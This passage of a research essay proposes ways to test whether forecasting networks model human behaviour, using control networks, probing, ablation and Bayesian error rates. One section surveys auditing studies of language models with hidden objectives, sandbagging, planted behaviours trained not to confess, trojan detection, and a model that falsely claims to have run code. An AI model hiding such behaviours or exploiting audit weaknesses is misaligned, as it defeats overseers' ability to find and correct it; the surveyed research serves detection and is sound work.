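Researchers can also compare the two networks by training both further to predict people's choices and counting how many examples each needs to reach a set accuracy. Suppose the task is to predict the share of drivers who detour each day. If the full-data network needs 200 days of examples and the restricted one needs 2,000, the full-data network probably already had some related structure, such as an estimate of traffic. This method can reveal structure that a linear probe misses, because further training can adjust every layer.

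However, better general features also speed up learning. The full-data network might represent wind more accurately, which would help it learn almost anything about pollution. To measure this effect, researchers could also teach both networks something unrelated to people, such as predicting desert dust. If the full-data network needs 500 days of examples and the restricted one needs 1,000, general features account for about a factor of two in learning speed. The remaining factor of five on detours is better evidence of a human model.

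The protein experiments show how large this confound can be. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered network further on laboratory measurements of mutations in nonviral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered network. Since the added data were all nonviral, the network had become better at the task in general. On another set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33 percent of the gap. After the unfiltered network received this training too, it still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered network on the first set.

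A network's size also affects the count. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger networks improved faster with each step of further training but still needed more training in total, because filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Rathi and Radford found that larger networks needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine, while in the protein experiments the share grew with network size. Researchers should therefore compare networks of the same size.

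Slow relearning does not prove that a network lacks related structure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models on text with medical documents filtered out. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model that also had suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Neither model had learned medicine from the removed documents, so much of this difference probably comes from suppression interfering with learning.

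Poor initial performance doesn't reliably predict slow relearning either. Glarou and Jaggi applied a different suppression method to another filtered model after its training ended. That model started with larger errors on medical questions than the model suppressed during training, but caught up after only 0.15 million tokens.

The choice of test matters even more. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on about 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up. One likely reason is that *Deep Ignorance* tested its models on factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning the vocabulary and style of journal articles.

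### Hiding information on purpose

In 2021, Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people from an AI could make it more honest. He worried that a system trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a person would say, even when the person would be wrong. If the system had too little information about people to predict their answers, training might favor honest answers instead.

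Christiano concluded that this was probably not a good approach. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, so he considered some leakage inevitable. The training answers would also reveal how people understand the world. A scenario-conditioned predictor avoids this second leak if it trains on measured outcomes.

Christiano's broader objection was that this would be security through obscurity, because safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working them out. The results with hidden cities support this concern. He preferred methods that would still work if the system had a good model of people.

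Developers could try to keep a network ignorant of certain facts by training it so that a second network, the adversary, cannot extract them from its activations. This works only for facts that the adversary cannot learn another way. The amount of traffic changes every day, so the adversary would have to get it from the activations. But drivers' dislike of tolls is much the same every day, so the adversary could learn it from its own training labels, and researchers would not know whether the first network had contained it. A proper test would require many worlds, with people behaving differently in each.

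In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated environment, which a program creates automatically, is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. To train an air-quality predictor, a program could simulate thousands of cities with random street maps and weather. Drivers would avoid tolls in some cities and ignore them in others. Researchers could train separate networks on the two groups of cities and test whether each network's activations reveal which kind of driver it learned from.

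The simulated cities could also supply the data for both networks in a paired experiment. The physics would be identical, so a difference between the networks could not come from unrealistic weather or chemistry. However, whoever writes the program chooses the speed limits and street layouts, which contain some information about people, and a result about simulated drivers might not hold for real ones.

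### Restricting the architecture

Developers can also leave the data complete and limit what the network can compute. *ElementaryNet* (D'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-player games in which both players act at the same time. A table gives both players' payoffs for every combination of actions. A strategic player predicts what the other will do and chooses a good response.

An earlier network called GameNet predicts people's choices in these games. Its first part is supposed to describe nonstrategic players, and later layers add players who respond to them. D'Eon and colleagues proved that the first part can reason strategically by itself, so a component's intended role is poor evidence of what it can compute. They found weights that make the first part predict that the opponent will pursue the highest possible payoff, and then respond to that prediction.

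ElementaryNet prevents this by compressing the payoffs. If a combination of actions gives one player $x$ and the other $y$, the network computes

$$\varphi(x, y) = \theta_x x + \theta_y y$$

and the later layers receive only this number. A strategic player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's choice, and needs their own payoffs to choose a response. The single number cannot supply both. For example, if $\varphi$ is the sum of the payoffs, a result of 9 and 1 looks the same as a result of 1 and 9. ElementaryNet computes four such numbers for every combination, but it processes each separately and only averages the resulting predictions. D'Eon and colleagues proved that this design cannot represent a strategic player of the kind they define.

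They tested the networks on 26,553 of people's choices in 366 games from 12 studies, repeating the training 250 times with different divisions of the games. ElementaryNet alone did worse than a baseline that has only two adjustable parameters and combines players who choose at random with players who reason strategically, but GameNet's first part did about as well as a five-parameter strategic model. ElementaryNet did about as well as the full GameNet when the researchers added one level of players who respond to its predictions. It did substantially worse with two or three levels than with one, perhaps because the larger models overfitted the data.

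We learn more about the form of a human model from this restriction than from withholding data. ElementaryNet learned from the same human choices as GameNet, so it could store many regularities in how people play, and it lacked only the ability to predict another player and respond. Adding that ability restored its accuracy, so its lower accuracy probably came from missing strategic reasoning and not from a general shortage of information about people.

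A similar design could test whether air-quality forecasts need an agent model. The network would estimate the traffic on each road from only that road's toll and travel time, so it could not compare routes. It would then calculate how the wind spreads the exhaust and add up the pollution from all the roads. In the earlier example, raising the charge to $15 sends most drivers to the highway, and a $6 highway toll brings many of them back. The restricted network would not predict their return, because the highway toll could not affect its estimate of traffic in the zone.

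Developers could then add an explicit step that divides drivers among routes according to each route's total cost. If this restored the lost accuracy, it would show that good forecasts depend on comparing incentives, but not that an ordinary network compares them, since a network trained on only a few combinations of tolls could store the result for each. Adding up pollution from separate roads is also only an approximation for nitrogen dioxide, which reacts with ozone. Researchers could estimate the resulting error by comparing the networks over periods when tolls and travel times stayed the same.

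## Designing a test that could support either answer

Input-output tests, probing, ablation and restricted training can all falsely report a human model in a network that has none, or miss one in a network that has it. A result therefore means little until researchers know how often the test makes each error. They can measure this on control networks whose contents they already know. Such networks can come from a simulated city but not a real one, because nobody knows exactly what rules real drivers follow.

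### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run this proposed experiment. The simulated city has a charging zone, a highway around it, a train line, and a dozen stations that measure nitrogen dioxide. Every morning the simulation picks the charge, a highway toll and a delay from roadworks at random, so the conditional and interventional predictions are the same. The network predicts the day's pollution at each station from these three values, the date, the weather and the past two weeks of pollution readings, without ever receiving a traffic count.

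Researchers would keep the physics fixed and run the city with four kinds of drivers:

- Drivers who ignore incentives. A random share of them sets out each hour, whatever the day or the price.
- Drivers with fixed habits. They follow the same timetable every week and take the highway whenever the charge exceeds a personal limit, such as $12.
- Drivers with hidden traits. They have the same habits, but the number who work from home drifts from day to day, and no input reports it.
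- Drivers with goals. They also have timetables and days at home, but when they travel, they take whichever route costs them least in money and time.

Researchers would train 20 networks from scratch in each of these worlds, with different starting weights and street maps. Networks from the first world can learn nothing about people from their data except the average amount of exhaust. If we ignore that average, these networks serve as controls without a human model.

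Networks trained in the fourth world are less certain controls, because some might store the effects of many tolls and delays without comparing routes. Researchers would therefore train 20 more networks in that world, each with a planted human model, which is an explicit step that calculates each route's cost and divides the drivers accordingly.

They would then run the same tests on a network with the same inputs, trained on real records from several cities with varied tolls.

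Privacy researchers already use a similar design. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) describes attacks that try to identify which of several possible datasets a network was trained on. The attacker trains "shadow models" with the target's architecture on each candidate dataset, then trains a classifier to recognize the dataset from the shadow models' weights or outputs. Researchers could add such a classifier to the city experiment, but it would need a "none of these worlds" category, because a real city will differ from all four.

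Researchers should set each test's threshold on half of the control networks and measure its error rates on the other half, because detectors can overfit to the networks used to develop them. This happened easily in TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that tested detectors for trojans, which are hidden behaviors that a network shows only when its input contains a certain trigger (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). Many detectors were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so the control networks should share the settings of the network trained on real records.

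### Expected results

To compare probe scores fairly, researchers would probe all the networks on the same days, taken from the fourth world. If they probed the first world's networks on days from that world, the probes would fail simply because the inputs contained nothing to find. Ablation and restricted training depend on accuracy, which researchers would measure on days from each network's own world.

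| Human model | Probing | Ablation | Incentive change | Restricted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Number of people at home no easier to read than from the controls | No more damage than a random edit | Highway toll does not affect the zone forecast | No gap |
| Aggregate regularity | Same as for none | Erasing the weekday removes the Sunday dip | Highway toll does not affect the zone forecast | Gap in ordinary weeks |
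| Latent human state | Number of people at home easier to read than from the controls | Erasing that number worsens forecasts, mostly on calm working days | Highway toll does not affect the zone forecast | Gap, largest when unusually many people stay home |
| Agent model | Same as for latent human state | Erasing a route's cost ruins forecasts for untried combinations | Highway toll raises the zone forecast, unless the highway is closed | Gap, largest for untried combinations |
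| Hypotheses the test can separate | None or aggregate regularity from latent human state or agent model | Any pair, if researchers know what to erase | Agent model from the other three | None from the other three |

In the probing column, the controls are the raw inputs, an untrained network, and labels shuffled among days with the same place in the calendar. Probing for route costs would not help identify an agent model, because a linear probe could calculate most of a route's cost directly from the inputs. That cost is roughly the toll plus 30 cents per minute of travel.

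For the incentive-change column, we assume that the network was not trained on the tested combination of tolls and delays. In the restricted-training column, the gap is the difference in accuracy between the network and a network from the first world.

Researchers learn more from a whole row than from any one cell. Suppose the network trained on real records is more accurate than its restricted twin, and a probe can read the number of people at home, but adding a highway toll does not change the zone forecast. That combination would support a latent human state and count against an agent model.

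An experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues suggests another way to separate a latent human state from a weekly pattern. Halfway through some of their cooking games, they replaced the network's partner with one who had the opposite strengths. The network reassigned the tasks, soup production recovered, and the network's memory came to resemble its memory in games played entirely with the second kind of partner. In the simulated city, researchers could similarly double the number of people working from home without warning and check whether the network's error shrinks over the following days, as in the lockdown example.

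### How much a positive result should change our minds

Suppose a test flags 18 of the 20 networks with a planted human model and 4 of the 20 without one. These numbers are invented. Let $M$ mean that the network trained on real records contains a human model, and let $+$ mean that the test flags it. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid +)}{P(\text{not } M \mid +)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(+ \mid M)}{P(+ \mid \text{not } M)}$$

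The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If the odds were even before the test, they become 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82 percent. For a negative result the ratio is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, and the probability falls to about 11 percent. The effect of either result depends on the starting point:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
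|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | 98% | 53% |

The controls make the result informative. If the test had flagged 18 of 20 networks in both groups, the ratio would be 1, and a positive result would not change the probability.

Twenty networks per group give only rough estimates of these rates. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 68 to 99 percent for the first rate and from about 6 to 44 percent for the second. Depending on where the true rates fall within those intervals, a positive result could raise a 50 percent probability to anywhere between 61 and 95 percent. With 200 networks per group and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 76 and 86 percent. Forecasting networks can be small enough to make training this many practical.

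A second test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 95 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. They often aren't, because ablation usually erases whatever a probe has found, so a probe that detects temperature instead of traffic will cause errors in both tests. Researchers should count how many control networks both tests flag and calculate the probability from those joint rates.

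### Testing for many decisions

A city has many unfixed human decisions, and testing for each one creates another chance of a false alarm. Suppose researchers test for ten decisions in a network that models none of them. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The partial claim requires only one modeled decision, so this procedure would appear to confirm it almost every time. It would often fail to confirm the universal claim even if the network modeled all ten decisions, because a test that finds each with probability 0.9 would find all ten only 35 percent of the time.

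Neuroscientists have a well-known example of the first problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems and proposes comparing each finding with the same analysis of randomized networks. If $T$ is the score of the network under study and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ control networks, the p-value is

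$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

The p-value is the probability that the network would rank as high as it does if it were no different from the controls. A network that beats all 20 controls has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With ten decisions, the simplest correction divides the threshold by ten. Each decision then needs a p-value of 0.005, which requires at least 199 controls. An alternative is to record each control network's highest score across all ten decisions and compare it with the highest score of the network trained on real records. Twenty controls are enough again with this method, provided that the scores for different decisions are on the same scale.

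Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which suits the partial claim. *Go Figure* (2025), which revisits the salmon study, also mentions corrections based on the false discovery rate. These limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged decisions, so they would suit researchers who want a list of the decisions a network models and can tolerate a few mistakes in it.

No correction will help if the controls are too weak. *Dead Salmons* describes an experiment that used linear probes to predict from BERT's activations whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Networks from the first world would be a stricter control than random ones, because they have learned the city's physics and lack only the information about people.

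### What a negative result needs

Researchers can judge a negative result only if they set the smallest effect of interest beforehand. In the invented city used earlier, knowing what drivers do reduces log loss by at most 0.19 bits on a calm working day with the charge. Researchers might set the minimum at 0.02 bits, about a tenth of that.

Suppose erasing a traffic estimate increases log loss by 0.003 bits, with a standard error of 0.005. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.013 bits, so the result rules out an effect of 0.02 bits. If the standard error were 0.02, the same measured effect would have an upper end of 0.042 bits. That result would be inconclusive, and researchers should not report it as evidence that the network has no human model.

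This calculation assumes that the researchers erased the right thing. To check, they can run a version of the simulated city in which the decision is worth 0.02 bits and see how often their tests detect a human model. If the tests flag only 6 of 20 networks with a human model and 4 of 20 without one, a negative result lowers the probability that a network has a human model only from 50 to 47 percent.

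A test that finds strong effects may still miss weak ones, as results from TrojAI show. Reese and colleagues tried existing detectors on trojans that worked less reliably than those in the official test sets. They scored the detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a trojaned network above a clean one. For networks that answer questions about a text, the median score fell by less than 0.05. For larger language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the strong trojans, but some of them did much worse on the weaker ones, and the worst scored close to chance.

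### How often auditors find planted properties

In an auditing game, one team gives a network a hidden property and another team tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective. Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, as described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). A single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents helped.

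*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of a language model and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about the behavior. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared a retrained model's word probabilities on unrelated text with the original model's, and looked for words that had become more likely. The paper also describes an earlier game in which auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming.

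Two other studies used networks more like an air-quality predictor. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) removed parts of 2,104 networks from the first two TrojAI rounds and used the results to judge which had trojans. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, auditors received two similar image networks and had to say which one had learned a harmful behavior.

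| Game | Method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic's 2025 game | Many AI agents, pooled | 42% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench | Chat and many generated prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% of attempts |
| Underperforming models | Human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
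| Language model with 52 planted biases | Comparing word probabilities | More than a third of biases |
| TrojAI, first two rounds | Removing parts of the network | 69.7% and 82.4% of networks |
| Pairs of image networks | Adversarial attacks, with hints | 100% of choices |

The AuditBench agents gained less from tools that look inside the model. On the models that were easiest to audit, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, the agents did slightly worse with them. Across all the tools, the average success rate on the hardest group was 22.2 percent.

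These language-model results carry over poorly to small numerical predictors. The best AuditBench tools worked by getting the model to write revealing text, which an air-quality network cannot do. But the AuditBench agent had to search without a known target, whereas researchers in the city experiment would look for a specific property, such as an estimate of how many people are at home. All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behavior, so the results give no false-alarm rate, which we would need to calculate a likelihood ratio. The game with underperforming models did include three normal ones, but the auditors gave fewer correct answers than the two or three they could expect from tossing a coin.

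TrojAI is a closer comparison because it trained many networks with and without a planted property, often from scratch. If the pruning method made errors equally often on both kinds of network, its 82.4 percent accuracy in the second round would give a likelihood ratio of 4.7, close to the 4.5 in the invented example. Reese and colleagues also found that analyzing weights worked best on small networks when detectors had reference networks to compare them with, as in the city experiment.

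A trojan has no effect until its trigger appears, while a human model may affect every forecast. That could make a human model easier to find by ablation but also harder to separate from the rest of the network.

In TrojAI, detectors also raised false alarms on some clean networks. These networks had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, that closely resembled trojans. A network from the first world might similarly combine wind and recent pollution in a way that happens to resemble a traffic estimate. Researchers would need to test many such networks to find out how often this happens.

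### Objections and replies

Planted models of human behavior may be easier to find than learned ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in AuditBench, where the behaviors came from short, narrow retraining. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the behavioral changes from retraining were concentrated along a dominant direction in the weight changes, which makes them easier to isolate. How a property is planted also affects how easy it is to find. In one TrojAI experiment, linear probes scored 0.998 on average when the planted response had always come immediately after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

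The best reply is to include networks that learned about drivers without any help. The ordinary networks from the fourth world train from scratch and only on pollution forecasts, just like the network trained on real records. Researchers could pick out those that correctly predict untried combinations of tolls and closures, and see how often probing and ablation flag them. (They could not use these networks to evaluate the incentive-change test, since they would have used the same kind of test to select them.)

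If the tests flagged only 9 of 20 such networks, the likelihood ratio for a positive result would fall from 4.5 to 2.25. A positive result would raise a 50 percent probability to 69 percent, and a negative result would lower it only to 41 percent. Researchers should report these weaker figures because they come from the more realistic controls.

There is also some evidence that one method can find both planted and naturally learned properties. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a variant of the relearning-speed test that retrains only a small random fraction of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behavior. The method separated five models with planted behaviors from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do.

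They then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, a behavior nobody had planted. Retraining 5 percent of the adjustable weights produced 64 percent of the effect of retraining all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that an extensive search had not found in the model.

Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also works only with a suitable fraction of weights. With too few, no model learns the behavior, and with too many, every model does. In the city experiment, researchers could use the control networks to choose the fraction.

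A test that works on the simulated city's drivers might fail on records of real commuters, who copy their neighbors, misjudge travel times and forget about the charge. *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* offers a precedent for training comparison networks only on synthetic records, but calls the approach underexplored.

One reply is that researchers need the simulation only to measure the tests' error rates, which does not require a correct theory of commuters. They can vary the drivers' rules widely and check whether the error rates stay about the same.

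Researchers could also plant a known decision rule in real data. For example, they could invent a fleet of delivery vans that avoids the zone whenever the charge exceeds $12, calculate the exhaust it would have produced in the recorded weather, and add that to the real pollution readings. Learning the vans' rule would help a network trained on the altered records make better predictions, and researchers would know exactly what the rule was. Everything else in the data, including the behavior of real drivers, would stay the same. If the tests could find the vans' rule in the network, their failure to find another decision with a similar effect on pollution would be much more convincing evidence that the network hadn't modeled it.

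This reply works less well for the incentive-change test, because with real records researchers can check whether the forecast changes when they enter an untried toll, but not whether that change is correct.

Larger networks may encode people differently, which would make error rates from small controls misleading. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became much less effective on large networks, and concluded that a large network with a simple task has more spare capacity to hide a trojan. Making the control networks the same size as the network trained on real records would address this directly, and training a few groups at other sizes would show whether the error rates change.

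That solution fails if the air-quality predictor is built on a large general-purpose model. TrojAI retrained existing models in all its rounds with large language models because training them from scratch would have cost too much. Researchers could retrain copies of the same general-purpose model in each of the four simulated worlds, but every copy would start with information about people from its original training. They would have no control that lacked a human model, and could test only whether training on pollution data had added to that information or changed how the model used it.
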